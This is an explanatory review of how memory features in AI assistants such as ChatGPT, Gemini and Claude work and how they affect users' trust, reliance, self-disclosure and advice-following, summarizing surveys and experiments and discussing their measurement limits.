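# How accumulated personalization changes user trust and reliance on AI assistants

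## What does an AI assistant remember, and how are trust and reliance measured?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. The best-known assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Early versions kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so a user who had explained her job on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. Since 2024 all three companies have added memory, which is information about a user that the assistant stores from earlier conversations and adds to the model's input in later ones. Memory is a form of personalization, which means adapting answers to what a system knows or infers about one person. The personalization accumulates because the stored information grows with use.

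Companies offer memory as a convenience, which it is, but it may also change how people treat the assistant. A user may defer more readily to a system that knows her circumstances, check its answers less, or grow attached to it. A system that holds details of her life may also be better able to influence her. Whether these effects occur depends partly on what assistants store. Finding out also requires measures that distinguish well-placed reliance from misplaced reliance, because it is reasonable to rely more on a good source of advice.

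### How memory works

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. Chatting with the assistant does not change them. At each turn, the model computes a reply from a block of text called the context, which contains the company's instructions, the conversation so far and the user's new message. Memory adds more text to the context.

An assistant's memory starts with information extracted from conversations. In ChatGPT's first design, the model wrote memory entries during a conversation. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, traced this in data that users had exported from their accounts. The model sent a short sentence about the user to an internal tool named "bio", which confirmed that the stored context had changed. A later design, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, uses a background process to build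 an ongoing picture of the user from many conversations. It also revises old entries, so that a trip planned for July becomes, in August, a trip already taken. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. Its help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, describes an older version that condensed chats into a summary every 24 hours and a current one that saves separate topics during the conversation.

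The company then stores the result as text attached to the user's account. ChatGPT keeps a list of sentences or a broader summary, and Claude keeps a set of short topic files. This text is separate from the conversations it came from, so in both products, deleting a chat may not delete the memory that came from it.

The model receives only part of the stored information at a time. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the system looks for personal context when that context is likely to improve the response. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail. Paying Claude users can also have it search their past conversations using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model.

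Finally, the software inserts the selected text into the context, where the model processes it like any other text. In OpenAI's example, a diver asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, the reply is a generic shopping list, and the diver has to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, the context includes the make of the camera, housing and flash units, and the reply recommends a specific trigger.

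A profile that the user fills in reaches the model the same way. Examples are ChatGPT's custom instructions and the "Saved Info" page that Google gave Gemini's paying subscribers in November 2024 (Tom's Guide, *Google Gemini update just dropped with a game-changing memory feature*). The user knows what such a profile contains because she wrote it, but she may never have read what the assistant inferred from her chats.

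Memory does not require fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training the model on new data and so changes its weights. After fine-tuning, the information no longer exists as a passage that someone could read, correct or delete. The two are easy to confuse because companies may also train on users' conversations. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off, and Google lists its AI models among the services that Gemini users' data helps to improve. This training changes the model that everyone shares and does not build a private model of one customer.

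Because memory is only text in the context, researchers can ask the same model the same question with a memory present, absent or replaced with someone else's. They can then attribute the difference in the answers to the memory.

### Launches and defaults

OpenAI began testing memory with a small group of ChatGPT users on February 13, 2024 (*Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, 2024), and had extended saved memories to free accounts by that September. On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as saved memories. Paying subscribers got this first, and free users got a lighter version with only short-term continuity from June 3. In 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the memory system around background synthesis. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own test results, in which factual recall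 rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% and accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. By those figures, the new system still fails about one in six tests of factual recall and one in four tests of accuracy over time.

Google gave Gemini the ability to learn from past chats in August 2025 (Google, *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*). On February 26, 9to5Google (2026) reported that the feature was reaching free users everywhere except Europe, and a separate launch brought it to the United Kingdom. In November, Google added a page that sorts what Gemini has stored into categories such as relationships, work and interests (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). Anthropic was the last to add memory for consumers. The feature reached individual subscribers in October 2025 (MacRumors, 2025, *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users*)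 and free users in March (Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature*). In August 2026, Anthropic announced a single memory for chat and for Cowork, its product for delegating longer tasks (Anthropic, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*).

In October 2025, users had to turn on Claude's memory themselves. By November 2026, it was on by default for all individual plans, free and paid. It is also on by default for members of most organizations created since October 31, 2026, but members of older organizations must turn it on themselves. Claude does not store information about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics unless the user allows it.

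Google turned Gemini's memory on by default at the 2025 launch, and *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes the same default. Users choose separately whether to link Gmail, Photos and other Google services. OpenAI explains how to turn ChatGPT's memory off but does not state whether it starts on for personal accounts. Popular Science reports that it does. OpenAI keeps the newest version of memory off by default in its healthcare product and in workspaces for regulated industries. A consumer who has never opened the settings page can therefore expect any of the three assistants to be storing information about them.

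### What ChatGPT stored about 65 people

Dash and colleagues examined those notes in records donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The participants obtained their records using their right under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Nearly all were from the United States and Europe, and each had at least 100 conversations. Sixty-five of them had memory entries, 2,050 in total.

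Users had asked for only 84 of these entries (4%), and the system created the rest unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching users' messages for terms such as "remember" and "note that". The terms they list are English, and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 ChatGPT memory entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found no user command to save 95.36% of them. The search probably missed few commands, since it covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. Saving without a command is consistent with OpenAI's documentation, under which ChatGPT may keep useful details on its own initiative, and some users no doubt welcome it.

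Dash and colleagues estimated that 28% of the entries contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, most often names and details of economic or social identity. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model the participants had used, also labeled the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on this question.

The finding that 52% of entries held psychological insights is based on more reliable labeling, with 93% agreement, but the category is broad. It covers desires, intentions, emotions, beliefs, perceptions and knowledge, and 73% of these entries include desires. Even a note that someone wants to improve his self-regulation counts. Other entries are more intimate. One recorded a fear of failure over career decisions, and another noted that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

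In the paper, an average of 84% of the words in a memory also appeared somewhere in the user's history, which included earlier memories. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. The paper's summary describes the 84% as the share of memories directly grounded in what users said, although it measures word overlap.

A second test is more informative because an entry can match the conversation's words but not its meaning. GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the conversation and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings are unfair because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. Others reflect entries that inferred too much, such as a record that a user likes Nirvana, created after the user asked for bands like Nirvana.

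Zaman and Hoque describe another distortion, in which a passing complaint about a symptom is saved as a lasting trait of the user. In their own trials, they also found that ChatGPT's "memory updated" notice did not always appear when it saved something. A mistaken entry can therefore shape later advice without the user knowing it exists. Both studies examined the older list of saved sentences. The newer synthesized memory draws on more material and is harder to inspect because, as OpenAI cautions, the summary it shows users can omit details.

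### Trust, reliance and their measures

Trust is an attitude, a user's expectation that an assistant will help her reach her goals when she cannot be certain that it will. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks how strongly people agree that a system is dependable or competent. Reliance is behavior, such as using an assistant's output or adopting its advice. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but they don't have to. A person with a deadline may paste in an answer she partly doubts, and another may think highly of an assistant but still prefer to do her own calculations. A rise in trust scores is therefore weak evidence that people's behavior has changed.

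Reliance goes wrong in two directions. Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Where the experimenter knows the correct answers, each has a simple measure:

- P(accept | AI wrong), the share of the assistant's wrong answers that the user accepts, measures over-reliance.
- P(reject | AI right), the share of its correct answers that the user turns down, measures under-reliance.

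The overall acceptance rate mixes these with the quality of the assistant. If the assistant is right with probability *a*, then

P(accept) = *a* × [1 − P(reject | AI right)] + (1 − *a*) × P(accept | AI wrong).

A user who accepts right answers more often than wrong ones will accept more answers overall when the assistant improves, even if her judgment has not changed. Memory can have this effect because it can improve answers. For example, an assistant that knows which camera a diver owns can give a better answer about flash triggers.

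Many questions people ask an assistant, such as whether to leave a job, have no known correct answer. For these questions, experimenters can use the switch fraction. The user answers, sees the assistant's answer, and then answers again. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the assistant's answer. It directly measures the assistant's influence, but not whether that influence helped the user.

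A hypothetical example shows why no single number is enough to measure reliance. An assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions for a user, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Her own answers would differ from the assistant's on 45 of them. If she rejects an answer, she ends up right when the assistant was wrong and wrong when it was right. The first column of figures shows her starting point, and the others show two ways her reliance might grow.

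| | Starting point | Reliance rises, decisions improve | Reliance rises, decisions worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 72 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 9 | 18 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 64 | 81 | 78 |
| P(accept \| AI wrong) | 40% | 45% | 90% |
| P(reject \| AI right) | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| Switch fraction | 9 of 45 (20%) | 26 of 45 (58%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
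| Correct final decisions | 68 | 83 | 62 |

In both cases she accepts many more answers than before and the switch fraction more than doubles, so the cases would look similar to an experimenter who recorded only those figures. But in one case she has learned to stop rejecting good advice and makes 15 more correct decisions, despite a slight rise in over-reliance. In the other, she has nearly stopped catching errors and makes six fewer correct decisions.

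Decision accuracy is also an incomplete measure. A user who accepted all 100 answers would be right 80 times, up from her starting score of 68, but she would catch none of the assistant's mistakes. Whether the improvement is worth it depends on how much harm the 20 mistakes cause. Verification, which means checking an output against another source or one's own work before using it, is of interest because it is how a user comes to accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

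### Separating memory from repeated use

A person who has used an assistant for six months differs from a newcomer in at least two ways. The assistant has more information about her, and she has had time to form habits, learn what it does well and stop noticing its disclaimers. These changes are psychologically different, but they happen together in ordinary use. An exposure effect is a change that comes from repeated use, whether or not the assistant remembers the user.

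Separating the two takes a comparison group that uses the same assistant equally often without memory. Let R₁(t) be average reliance in session *t* among people with memory, and R₀(t) the same among people without it. The exposure effect is R₀(t) − R₀(1), the change over time when nothing is remembered. The memory effect is R₁(t) − R₀(t), the gap between the groups at the same session. In the first session there is nothing yet to remember, so random assignment should give both groups the same starting level. A study that simply follows people with memory from first session to last therefore measures

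R₁(t) − R₁(1) = [R₁(t) − R₀(t)] + [R₀(t) − R₀(1)],

the sum of the two effects. Suppose that acceptance climbs from 60% to 75% over a month among people with memory. That looks like a strong case against memory until one learns that acceptance in the other group climbed from 60% to 73%. Memory would account for two points of the fifteen.

Records of ordinary use rarely allow this comparison. Where memory is on by default, the people without it are largely those who turned it off, and they may have been more wary from the start. People who dislike an assistant also tend to stop using it, so long-term users are more likely to be those who view it favorably. The products also change. For example, a study of ChatGPT users that spans April 2025 covers two different memory systems.

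Random assignment deals with most of this, but the experimenter must also fix the number of sessions. If memory makes an assistant more pleasant to use, people who have it will come back more often, so memory will cause some of the difference in exposure. The experimenter must also either hold the quality of the answers constant or score right and wrong answers separately. Otherwise, a study may record greater deference when users have only noticed that the advice got better.

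## How do users react when an assistant shows that it remembers them?

An assistant can use what it remembers without drawing attention to it. A diver who asks about flash triggers, for example, may get a better answer and think no more about it. The assistant can also display its memory, by opening a reply with "Last week you told me" or by showing the user a page of notes about herself. There are several reasons to expect memory to raise trust, and several to expect displaying it to lower trust. These reasons lead to different predictions, so researchers can partly distinguish between them.

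### Why remembering might raise trust

The simplest reason users trust an assistant more when it remembers them is that memory improves its answers. A user who keeps getting advice that fits her equipment or her budget has evidence that the assistant is competent, and she is right to trust it more. If this were the only reason, trust would rise only where the answers improved, and an assistant that knew which camera she owned would not gain her confidence in its tax advice.

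*The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption* (Komiak and Benbasat, 2006) distinguishes cognitive trust, which rests on beliefs about what a system can do, from emotional trust, which is feeling comfortable relying on it. In an experiment with two commercial recommendation agents, programs that help online shoppers choose products, shoppers who perceived more personalization reported more trust of both kinds and were more willing to adopt the agent. When the agent would only advise the shopper, cognitive trust had some direct effect on willingness to adopt it. When the agent would make the choice, cognitive trust affected willingness only by way of emotional trust. Under this model, a shopper who thinks an agent is competent but feels uneasy about it will not let it choose for them.

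An agent had to do more than follow instructions to seem personal. In a 2003 dissertation, *The impact of internalization and familiarity on trust and adoption*, Komiak asked how well shoppers thought the agent represented their real needs, rather than the specifications they had typed in. That is close to what people mean by feeling understood. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), which drew on diaries and interviews from 24 people who sought emotional support from AI, participants described accurate understanding as crucial to their trust. If feeling understood increases trust, then trust can rise even when the advice is no better.

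*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, gave one group a chatbot that remembered bodily signals from a wearable device. These users doubted less often than the comparison group that the chatbot understood them. But the two groups rated the recommendations similarly, and most people in both found the suggestions generic or repetitive. The groups also differed in other ways, so the memory may not be why one group had fewer doubts.

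Users may also come to trust an assistant with memory gradually, over many sessions. According to social penetration theory, which psychologists developed to describe relationships between people, we weigh the risks and rewards of revealing something about ourselves and reveal more as trust grows. Similarly, a user might mention a worry, see a week later that the assistant remembers it, and then confide something larger. If so, users should be more willing to discuss sensitive subjects once they have discussed harmless ones. But people also confide in strangers on trains because they will never meet them again, so someone with an embarrassing problem may feel safer talking to an assistant that forgets.

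### Why remembering might lower trust

Information that makes a service useful can also make its users feel watched, a tension known as the personalization–privacy paradox. If users are reacting to a sense of intrusion, they should feel more uncomfortable the more sensitive the information is and the more openly the assistant shows that it remembers it.

Expectancy violations theory holds that people judge behavior by how far it departs from what they expected. *Remini* (2025) applies the theory to a chatbot that helps loved ones reminisce together. A departure can be welcome or unwelcome, so an assistant that unexpectedly recalls a detail could delight one user and disturb another. Either reaction should fade as users learn what the assistant remembers.

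Reactance is the resistance people put up when they sense that someone is trying to steer them. If conspicuous tailoring provokes reactance, it should make an assistant less persuasive, even if users think no less of its competence. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports a result consistent with this. Its 407 participants read about a fictional flood-barrier project and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments with everyone. For some participants, it said it would explain things in terms of the work, studies or hobbies they had listed beforehand, and it chose analogies to match. When the assistant's tone was neutral, this tailoring made it less persuasive, as measured by the change in participants' confidence in the experts.

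Reactance is only one possible explanation. Tailoring may also have made the argument harder to follow, for example by using an analogy from gardening to discuss flood sensors. Reactance also doesn't obviously explain why the tailored version regained its persuasiveness when the researchers added praise and emojis, which reduced persuasion when used alone. The differences in confidence did not carry over to decisions. In every version of the experiment, most participants who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, and tailoring made no detectable difference to how many did so. Yazan and colleagues also found no sign that tailoring had its effect through trust. The assistant had no memory of earlier conversations, so the experiment is evidence about open tailoring in general rather than about being remembered.

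### A chatbot that repeated what users had said

Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, tested three ways for a chatbot to show that it remembers earlier conversations. For three weeks, 169 people recruited through university notice boards had a short weekly conversation with a chatbot about flossing. For 58 of them, the chatbot quoted the previous week's answers word for word, as in "Last week you said 'My teeth sometimes hurt when I floss'". For another 56, it paraphrased them ("Last week you said that your teeth hurt"). For the remaining 55, it referred only in general terms to the earlier discussion. All three groups had the same number of sessions and answered the same questions, so repeated use cannot explain the differences between them.

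By the final week, the quotation and paraphrase groups both rated the chatbot as more engaged in the discussion (p = 0.044 and p = 0.002) and more intelligent (p = 0.030 and p = 0.009) than the comparison group did. Only paraphrasing raised ratings of competence. These analyses leave out eight people who contradicted themselves on the questions about engagement.

Participants treated recall as a sign of intelligence, even though quoting someone only requires copying stored text. Better-tailored advice cannot explain this, because the chatbot followed a script and gave the quotation and paraphrase groups no cleverer advice than it gave other participants. Part of the reaction may have been gratitude for a useful reminder, since some interviewees had forgotten what they wrote the week before. The better impressions did not make people more eager to keep using the chatbot or lead them to write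 longer answers, and the researchers did not measure trust.

The evidence on privacy is weaker. Only one of six statements about privacy showed a clear difference, with people whose chatbot quoted them worrying more that it was collecting too much personal information than the comparison group did (p = 0.023). Three other comparisons showed differences in the same direction but were not statistically significant. With six statements and three groups to compare, a single result of that size could be chance. Average agreement was below the midpoint of the scale for every statement, though conversations about divorce or debt might have produced different results.

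Interviews with 15 of the participants help to explain the ratings. Several recalled being startled when the chatbot first repeated their words, though some said that their concern then subsided. A few described quotation as "creepy" or "scary". One participant preferred quotation because she thought it meant that the chatbot had only stored her words, whereas a paraphrase meant that it had processed them. Ten of the 15 ranked paraphrase first, five ranked quotation first, and all put the version without specific references last. Some who had used that version doubted that the chatbot could understand them, so they kept their sentences simple.

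### A companion that remembers and a stranger that forgets

Users may react to an assistant's promise to remember them before it has remembered anything. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 Americans talk to a chatbot twice, about a day apart. For half the participants, the chatbot introduced itself as a friendly companion that would remember what they shared, and it displayed the first conversation above the second. For the rest, it introduced itself as a friendly stranger that would remember nothing. One session covered hobbies and tastes and the other covered loneliness and lost relationships, in random order.

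The order of topics mattered a good deal. Among people who began by discussing loneliness, those talking to the companion felt less comfortable than those talking to the stranger (5.2 against 5.9 on a seven-point scale). The chatbot had no earlier conversation to draw on yet, so the difference came from how it had described itself. Among people who began with books and music, the gap in comfort disappeared. In that group, the companion's users were more eager to continue after the first session than the stranger's (5.5 against 4.4), and they enjoyed the later conversation about loneliness more (5.7 against 4.8).

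Social penetration theory predicts this pattern, in which small disclosures lead to larger ones, but the support is moderate. Averaged over both orders, the framing made no significant difference to comfort, honesty, enjoyment or the wish to continue, so the findings depend on comparisons between groups of roughly thirty people. The framing also combined memory with friendship. Testing a chatbot that called itself a forgetful companion, or a stranger with a good memory, might have separated their effects.

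Participants also rated how close they felt to the chatbot, and the average rose from 2.60 after the first session to 2.89 after the second. It rose under both framings, and the slight rise among people whose chatbot had told them it would forget everything is an exposure effect.

### Finding out what ChatGPT has stored

In both experiments, participants knew what they had told the chatbot, which at most repeated or paraphrased it. Users of commercial assistants, by contrast, may discover notes they never asked for. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets*, and most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. Users had asked for very few of the entries that Dash and colleagues examined, which makes this surprise understandable.

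The interviewees thought memory helped to build a relationship, as human memory does, but they wanted to see and control more of it. They also thought ChatGPT's memory was more detailed and accurate than a person's. They may trust it too much, since some of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues checked had little or no support in the conversation.

Twenty interviews are too few to show how common the reaction is, and users who never look at the stored notes may never have it. The interviews were presented in April 2026 and probably also concern the older list of saved sentences rather than OpenAI's newer summary.

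Finding out what an assistant remembers may change what people tell it afterwards. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of personalization in software development, 14 of the 20 participants looked through their saved ChatGPT memories. Some said they might be more selective about what they shared in future, while others were content with memory as long as it produced helpful answers. Participants tended to prefer memory limited to a project over memory about themselves. Someone planning an app has a more obvious reason to want the assistant to remember the app's design than to remember her family.

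### Do people who perceive more personalization trust an assistant more?

In surveys, people who find a chatbot more personalized also tend to trust it more. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 1,343 people in seven countries who had used chatbots for emotional support. Perceived personalization predicted trust with a standardized coefficient of 0.26. If one user rates a chatbot's personalization one standard deviation higher than another user does, and they rate the other qualities in the model the same, the model predicts that the first user's trust will be 0.26 standard deviations higher.

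Perceived privacy, at 0.49, was a stronger predictor of trust than perceived personalization. If both relationships were causal, a memory feature that raised perceived personalization by one standard deviation would produce no net gain in trust if it also lowered perceived privacy by a little over half a standard deviation. The link between personalization and trust was strongest in France, Germany and the Netherlands and was not statistically significant in the combined British and American group.

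The survey measured how personalized a chatbot seemed, not whether it had a memory, so these figures do not show that memory causes trust. A good reply to one long, confessional message can feel personal without any stored information, and memory can improve a reply without the user noticing.

Trust may also come before personalization. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which users began to disclose personal matters to chatbots after gradually coming to trust them. A user who trusts an assistant tells it more, so it stores more and its replies become more personal. A correlation between trust and personalization in a one-time survey therefore can't show which caused the other.

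A general liking for the chatbot could also produce the correlation, because each person rated everything on the same questionnaire. If overall liking correlates at 0.7 with ratings of both personalization and trust, and nothing else connects the two ratings, they will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. In the survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues, the estimated correlations among the seven concepts ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 in size, which a strong overall attitude would tend to produce. Holding the other ratings constant removes some of this influence, but probably not all. The analysis also leaves out people too wary to have tried a chatbot for emotional support, and their absence could make the link look stronger or weaker than it is.

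Komiak and Benbasat ran an experiment, but their conclusions also rest on a statistical model of shoppers' perceptions, and the two commercial agents they compared may have differed in many ways besides personalization.

Length of use may be another common cause, since longer use gives an assistant more to remember and its user more time to get used to it. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a five-day trial of an advice chatbot, participants rated the chatbot more competent with each session, whether or not it remembered them.

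## Do people follow advice more when the assistant remembers them?

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a trial that separates the effect of memory from the effect of repeated use. They preregistered the trial, recording their main questions and planned analyses in advance.

### Five days of advice about relationships

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and analyzed data from the 992 who finished the study and passed at least one attention check. Participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days. They started with what they valued in a healthy relationship, then discussed showing affection, setting boundaries and a time when someone had hurt them. On the last day, they planned a difficult conversation.

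Participants had already completed a long survey about their personality, values, politics, recent life events and hobbies. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The first started afresh every day. The second received a summary of earlier sessions, updated after each one. The third received a profile that a language model had written from the person's survey answers.

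Unlike the flossing chatbot, which quoted its users, the chatbot in both personalized versions had instructions to use information about participants in its suggestions without mentioning that it had it. Participants still noticed the difference, rating the version with memory 0.80 points and the survey version 0.94 points more personalized than the version with neither, on a seven-point scale.

Being remembered did not make participants feel closer to the chatbot. Each day they chose one of seven pictures to show how close they felt to it, and the average rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last. Averaged over all sessions, closeness was 4.16 without memory, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey profile. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose from day to day, at about the same rate in all three groups.

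The ratings rose just as much when the chatbot forgot everything overnight, so the increase came from repeated exposure to the chatbot rather than from its memory. Dropout among people who disliked the chatbot can't explain the increase either, because the analysis includes only people who completed all five sessions. However, the ratings show a change in people's attitudes toward the chatbot, not in their reliance on it.

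### Impossible uses for a paperclip

To measure over-reliance, Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a separate task after the fifth session. They asked for up to 20 uses for a paperclip and promised ten cents for each one that was physically possible, plus two dollars if every use on the list was possible. Participants could open a window with suggestions from an AI assistant and copy as many as they liked. They did not know that ten of the 20 suggestions were plausible, such as resetting a router, and that the researchers considered the other ten impossible, such as slicing bread or extending a wifi signal. A single bad suggestion would cost a participant the two-dollar bonus, so there was a reason to check. (The researchers in fact paid everyone the full amount.)

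People whose chatbot had remembered them accepted, on average, 0.12 more of the ten impossible suggestions than people whose chatbot had not. The effect size was *d* = 0.05 (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores), and by convention 0.2 counts as small. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from 0.27 fewer suggestions to 0.51 more. Memory might therefore have lowered over-reliance, P(accept | AI wrong), by about three percentage points or raised it by about five.

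People whose assistant had memory accepted 0.48 more of the plausible suggestions (*d* = 0.17, p = 0.027). If both results are right, memory made people readier to accept good suggestions without making them much readier to accept bad ones, which would be an improvement. But the researchers had not preregistered this analysis or corrected it for the number of tests they ran. They examined many outcomes, and some would probably fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The interval for the impossible suggestions also includes a rise of 0.48. The trial therefore doesn't establish that memory affected the two kinds of suggestion differently.

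The task itself also has problems. Some of the "impossible" uses are arguably possible. A magnetized paperclip can serve as a compass needle, for example, so a participant who accepted that suggestion may have been well informed rather than credulous. More importantly, everyone saw the same prewritten suggestions, none of which drew on what the chatbot had learned. The task therefore tests whether five days of being remembered leave people more credulous about an assistant's suggestions in general, but not whether they would accept a wrong answer that memory had made more convincing, such as bad advice about a sister that correctly mentions last week's argument with her.

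The relationship trial included the task only once, so it also cannot show whether over-reliance grew with exposure, and the rise in competence ratings does not show this either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students talked repeatedly with helpful or unhelpful assistants. When they received no feedback on the conversations, their reliance did not change systematically with experience. Participants in the relationship trial could likewise have come to like the chatbot more without relying on it more.

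### Lower uptake on the first day

After each session, participants also rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. On the first day, people assigned to the version with memory scored 0.34 points lower than those assigned to the version without it (p = 0.003), and those with the survey version scored 0.39 points lower (p < 0.001).

*Tailored to you* suggests reactance as an explanation, since advice from a chatbot that seems to know someone too early might feel presumptuous. That could apply to the survey version, but the memory version had no personal information about the user on the first day. A more likely explanation, given in a footnote, is that the versions ran on different instructions. The instructions for both personalized versions described the chatbot as a personalized assistant and discouraged generic replies, even when no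 personal information was available yet. They also included a rule about matching the user's tone and emotional intensity, which the other version lacked. A chatbot that matches a hesitant user's tone may give less forceful advice.

The groups' instructions differed all week, so comparing the groups on the last day does not isolate the effect of memory either. Comparing how fast uptake changed is more informative. Uptake rose by 0.08 points per session without memory and by about 0.10 with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.45). From the first day to the last, that difference adds up to about 0.08 points (confidence interval roughly −0.12 to 0.28). Uptake rose faster with the survey version than without personalization (p = 0.046), closing about half of the initial gap. In the fitted model, people with memory still ended the week about a quarter of a point below those without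 it.

Memory may even have made people slightly warier of seeking advice from chatbots. At the end of the study, those who had used the version with memory agreed less than the comparison group that doing so is acceptable (0.22 points lower, p = 0.003). The survey group also agreed less, so the instructions could have caused this difference too.

### What people told the chatbot, and whom else they would ask

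Memory made no detectable difference to the trial's preregistered measures of self-disclosure, which were questionnaires. The researchers also used a language model to count the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in participants' messages. This count rose by 0.252 per session with memory, about 60% faster than the 0.156 per session without it (p = 0.011). The additional disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences.

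If memory does lead people to disclose more, the effect could grow over time, because the assistant can draw on those disclosures in later conversations. People may also not notice that they are disclosing more, since those whose chatbot had memory did not describe their conversations as more intimate. However, the analysis was exploratory, and it counted a taste in films the same as a confession of infidelity. Other kinds of memory may have the opposite effect. In *MEM-STRESS*, people whose chatbot remembered signals from a wearable device wrote less in their chats and reflections than the comparison group. The memory may have replaced some of their own reflection, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

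Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants, before and after the five days, how comfortable they would be seeking personal advice from a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend and an expert such as a therapist. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot than any of the people. In the group without memory, comfort with the chatbot was 0.62 points higher than with friends and 0.66 points higher than with experts on a seven-point scale, after adjusting for earlier answers. Memory had no detectable effect on comfort with the chatbot.

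Comfort with human advisers fell both with and without memory, so the decline does not require memory. In the survey group, comfort with friends and experts held steady. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a large file of personal facts seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, but they did not test this. It is also unclear whether talking to an AI caused the decline in the other groups. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and the assigned topics had participants think about people who had drained or hurt them, which over a week might itself have made them less eager to confide in others.

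### How small an effect could the trial detect?

The researchers planned for 380 people per group, which would have given them at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.30. They ended up with about 330 per group, assuming that the groups were roughly equal. For two groups of *n* people each, the standard error of *d* is approximately

√(2/*n*) = √(2/330) ≈ 0.08.

A difference therefore has to be about twice that, or 0.15, to reach statistical significance. If the true effect is smaller, the trial will usually miss it. The table gives the chances of detecting an effect in a simple comparison of two groups. Correcting for multiple tests would lower them.

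| True effect (*d*) | Chance of a significant result with 330 people per group |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 25% |
| 0.20 | 73% |
| 0.30 | 97% |

The trial is thus good evidence that a few days of memory do not have a large effect on over-reliance, but weak evidence that they have no effect. An effect of 0.10 might be too small for a single user to notice, but it would change many decisions in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

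### Advice that people report following weeks later

A larger experiment found an effect of about that size from giving the assistant personal information about the user, though not memory of earlier conversations. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people from a representative British sample. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, and reported two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice.

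For a random half of these conversations, the researchers gave GPT-4o the person's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers to questions about the problem. In the other half, it had only what the person typed during the chat. With the extra information, 77.7% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6% without it. The 95% interval for this 4.1-percentage-point difference runs from 0.2 to 8 points, so it only just excludes zero. The researchers also varied how much the instructions stressed safety and how specific the advice was, but neither reliably affected whether people followed it.

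Most people in this experiment followed the advice of an assistant that knew nothing about them beforehand, and personal information increased this only a little. The 73.6% may be inflated because it is self-reported and participants may have wanted to seem cooperative. Even in a comparison group that chatted about hobbies, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

The 4.1-point difference is equivalent to a *d* of about 0.10. The Google DeepMind trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of that size, so its null result is compatible with the positive result.

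The extra compliance is not necessarily bad. GPT-4o gave advice about equally often with and without the personal information, so a larger number of suggestions does not explain the difference. Luettgau and colleagues think the information probably helped the model fit its advice to people's circumstances. People who followed personalized advice also rated it slightly more helpful than people who followed generic advice rated theirs. The experiment cannot confirm that the personalized advice was better, because questions about careers and relationships have no agreed correct answers.

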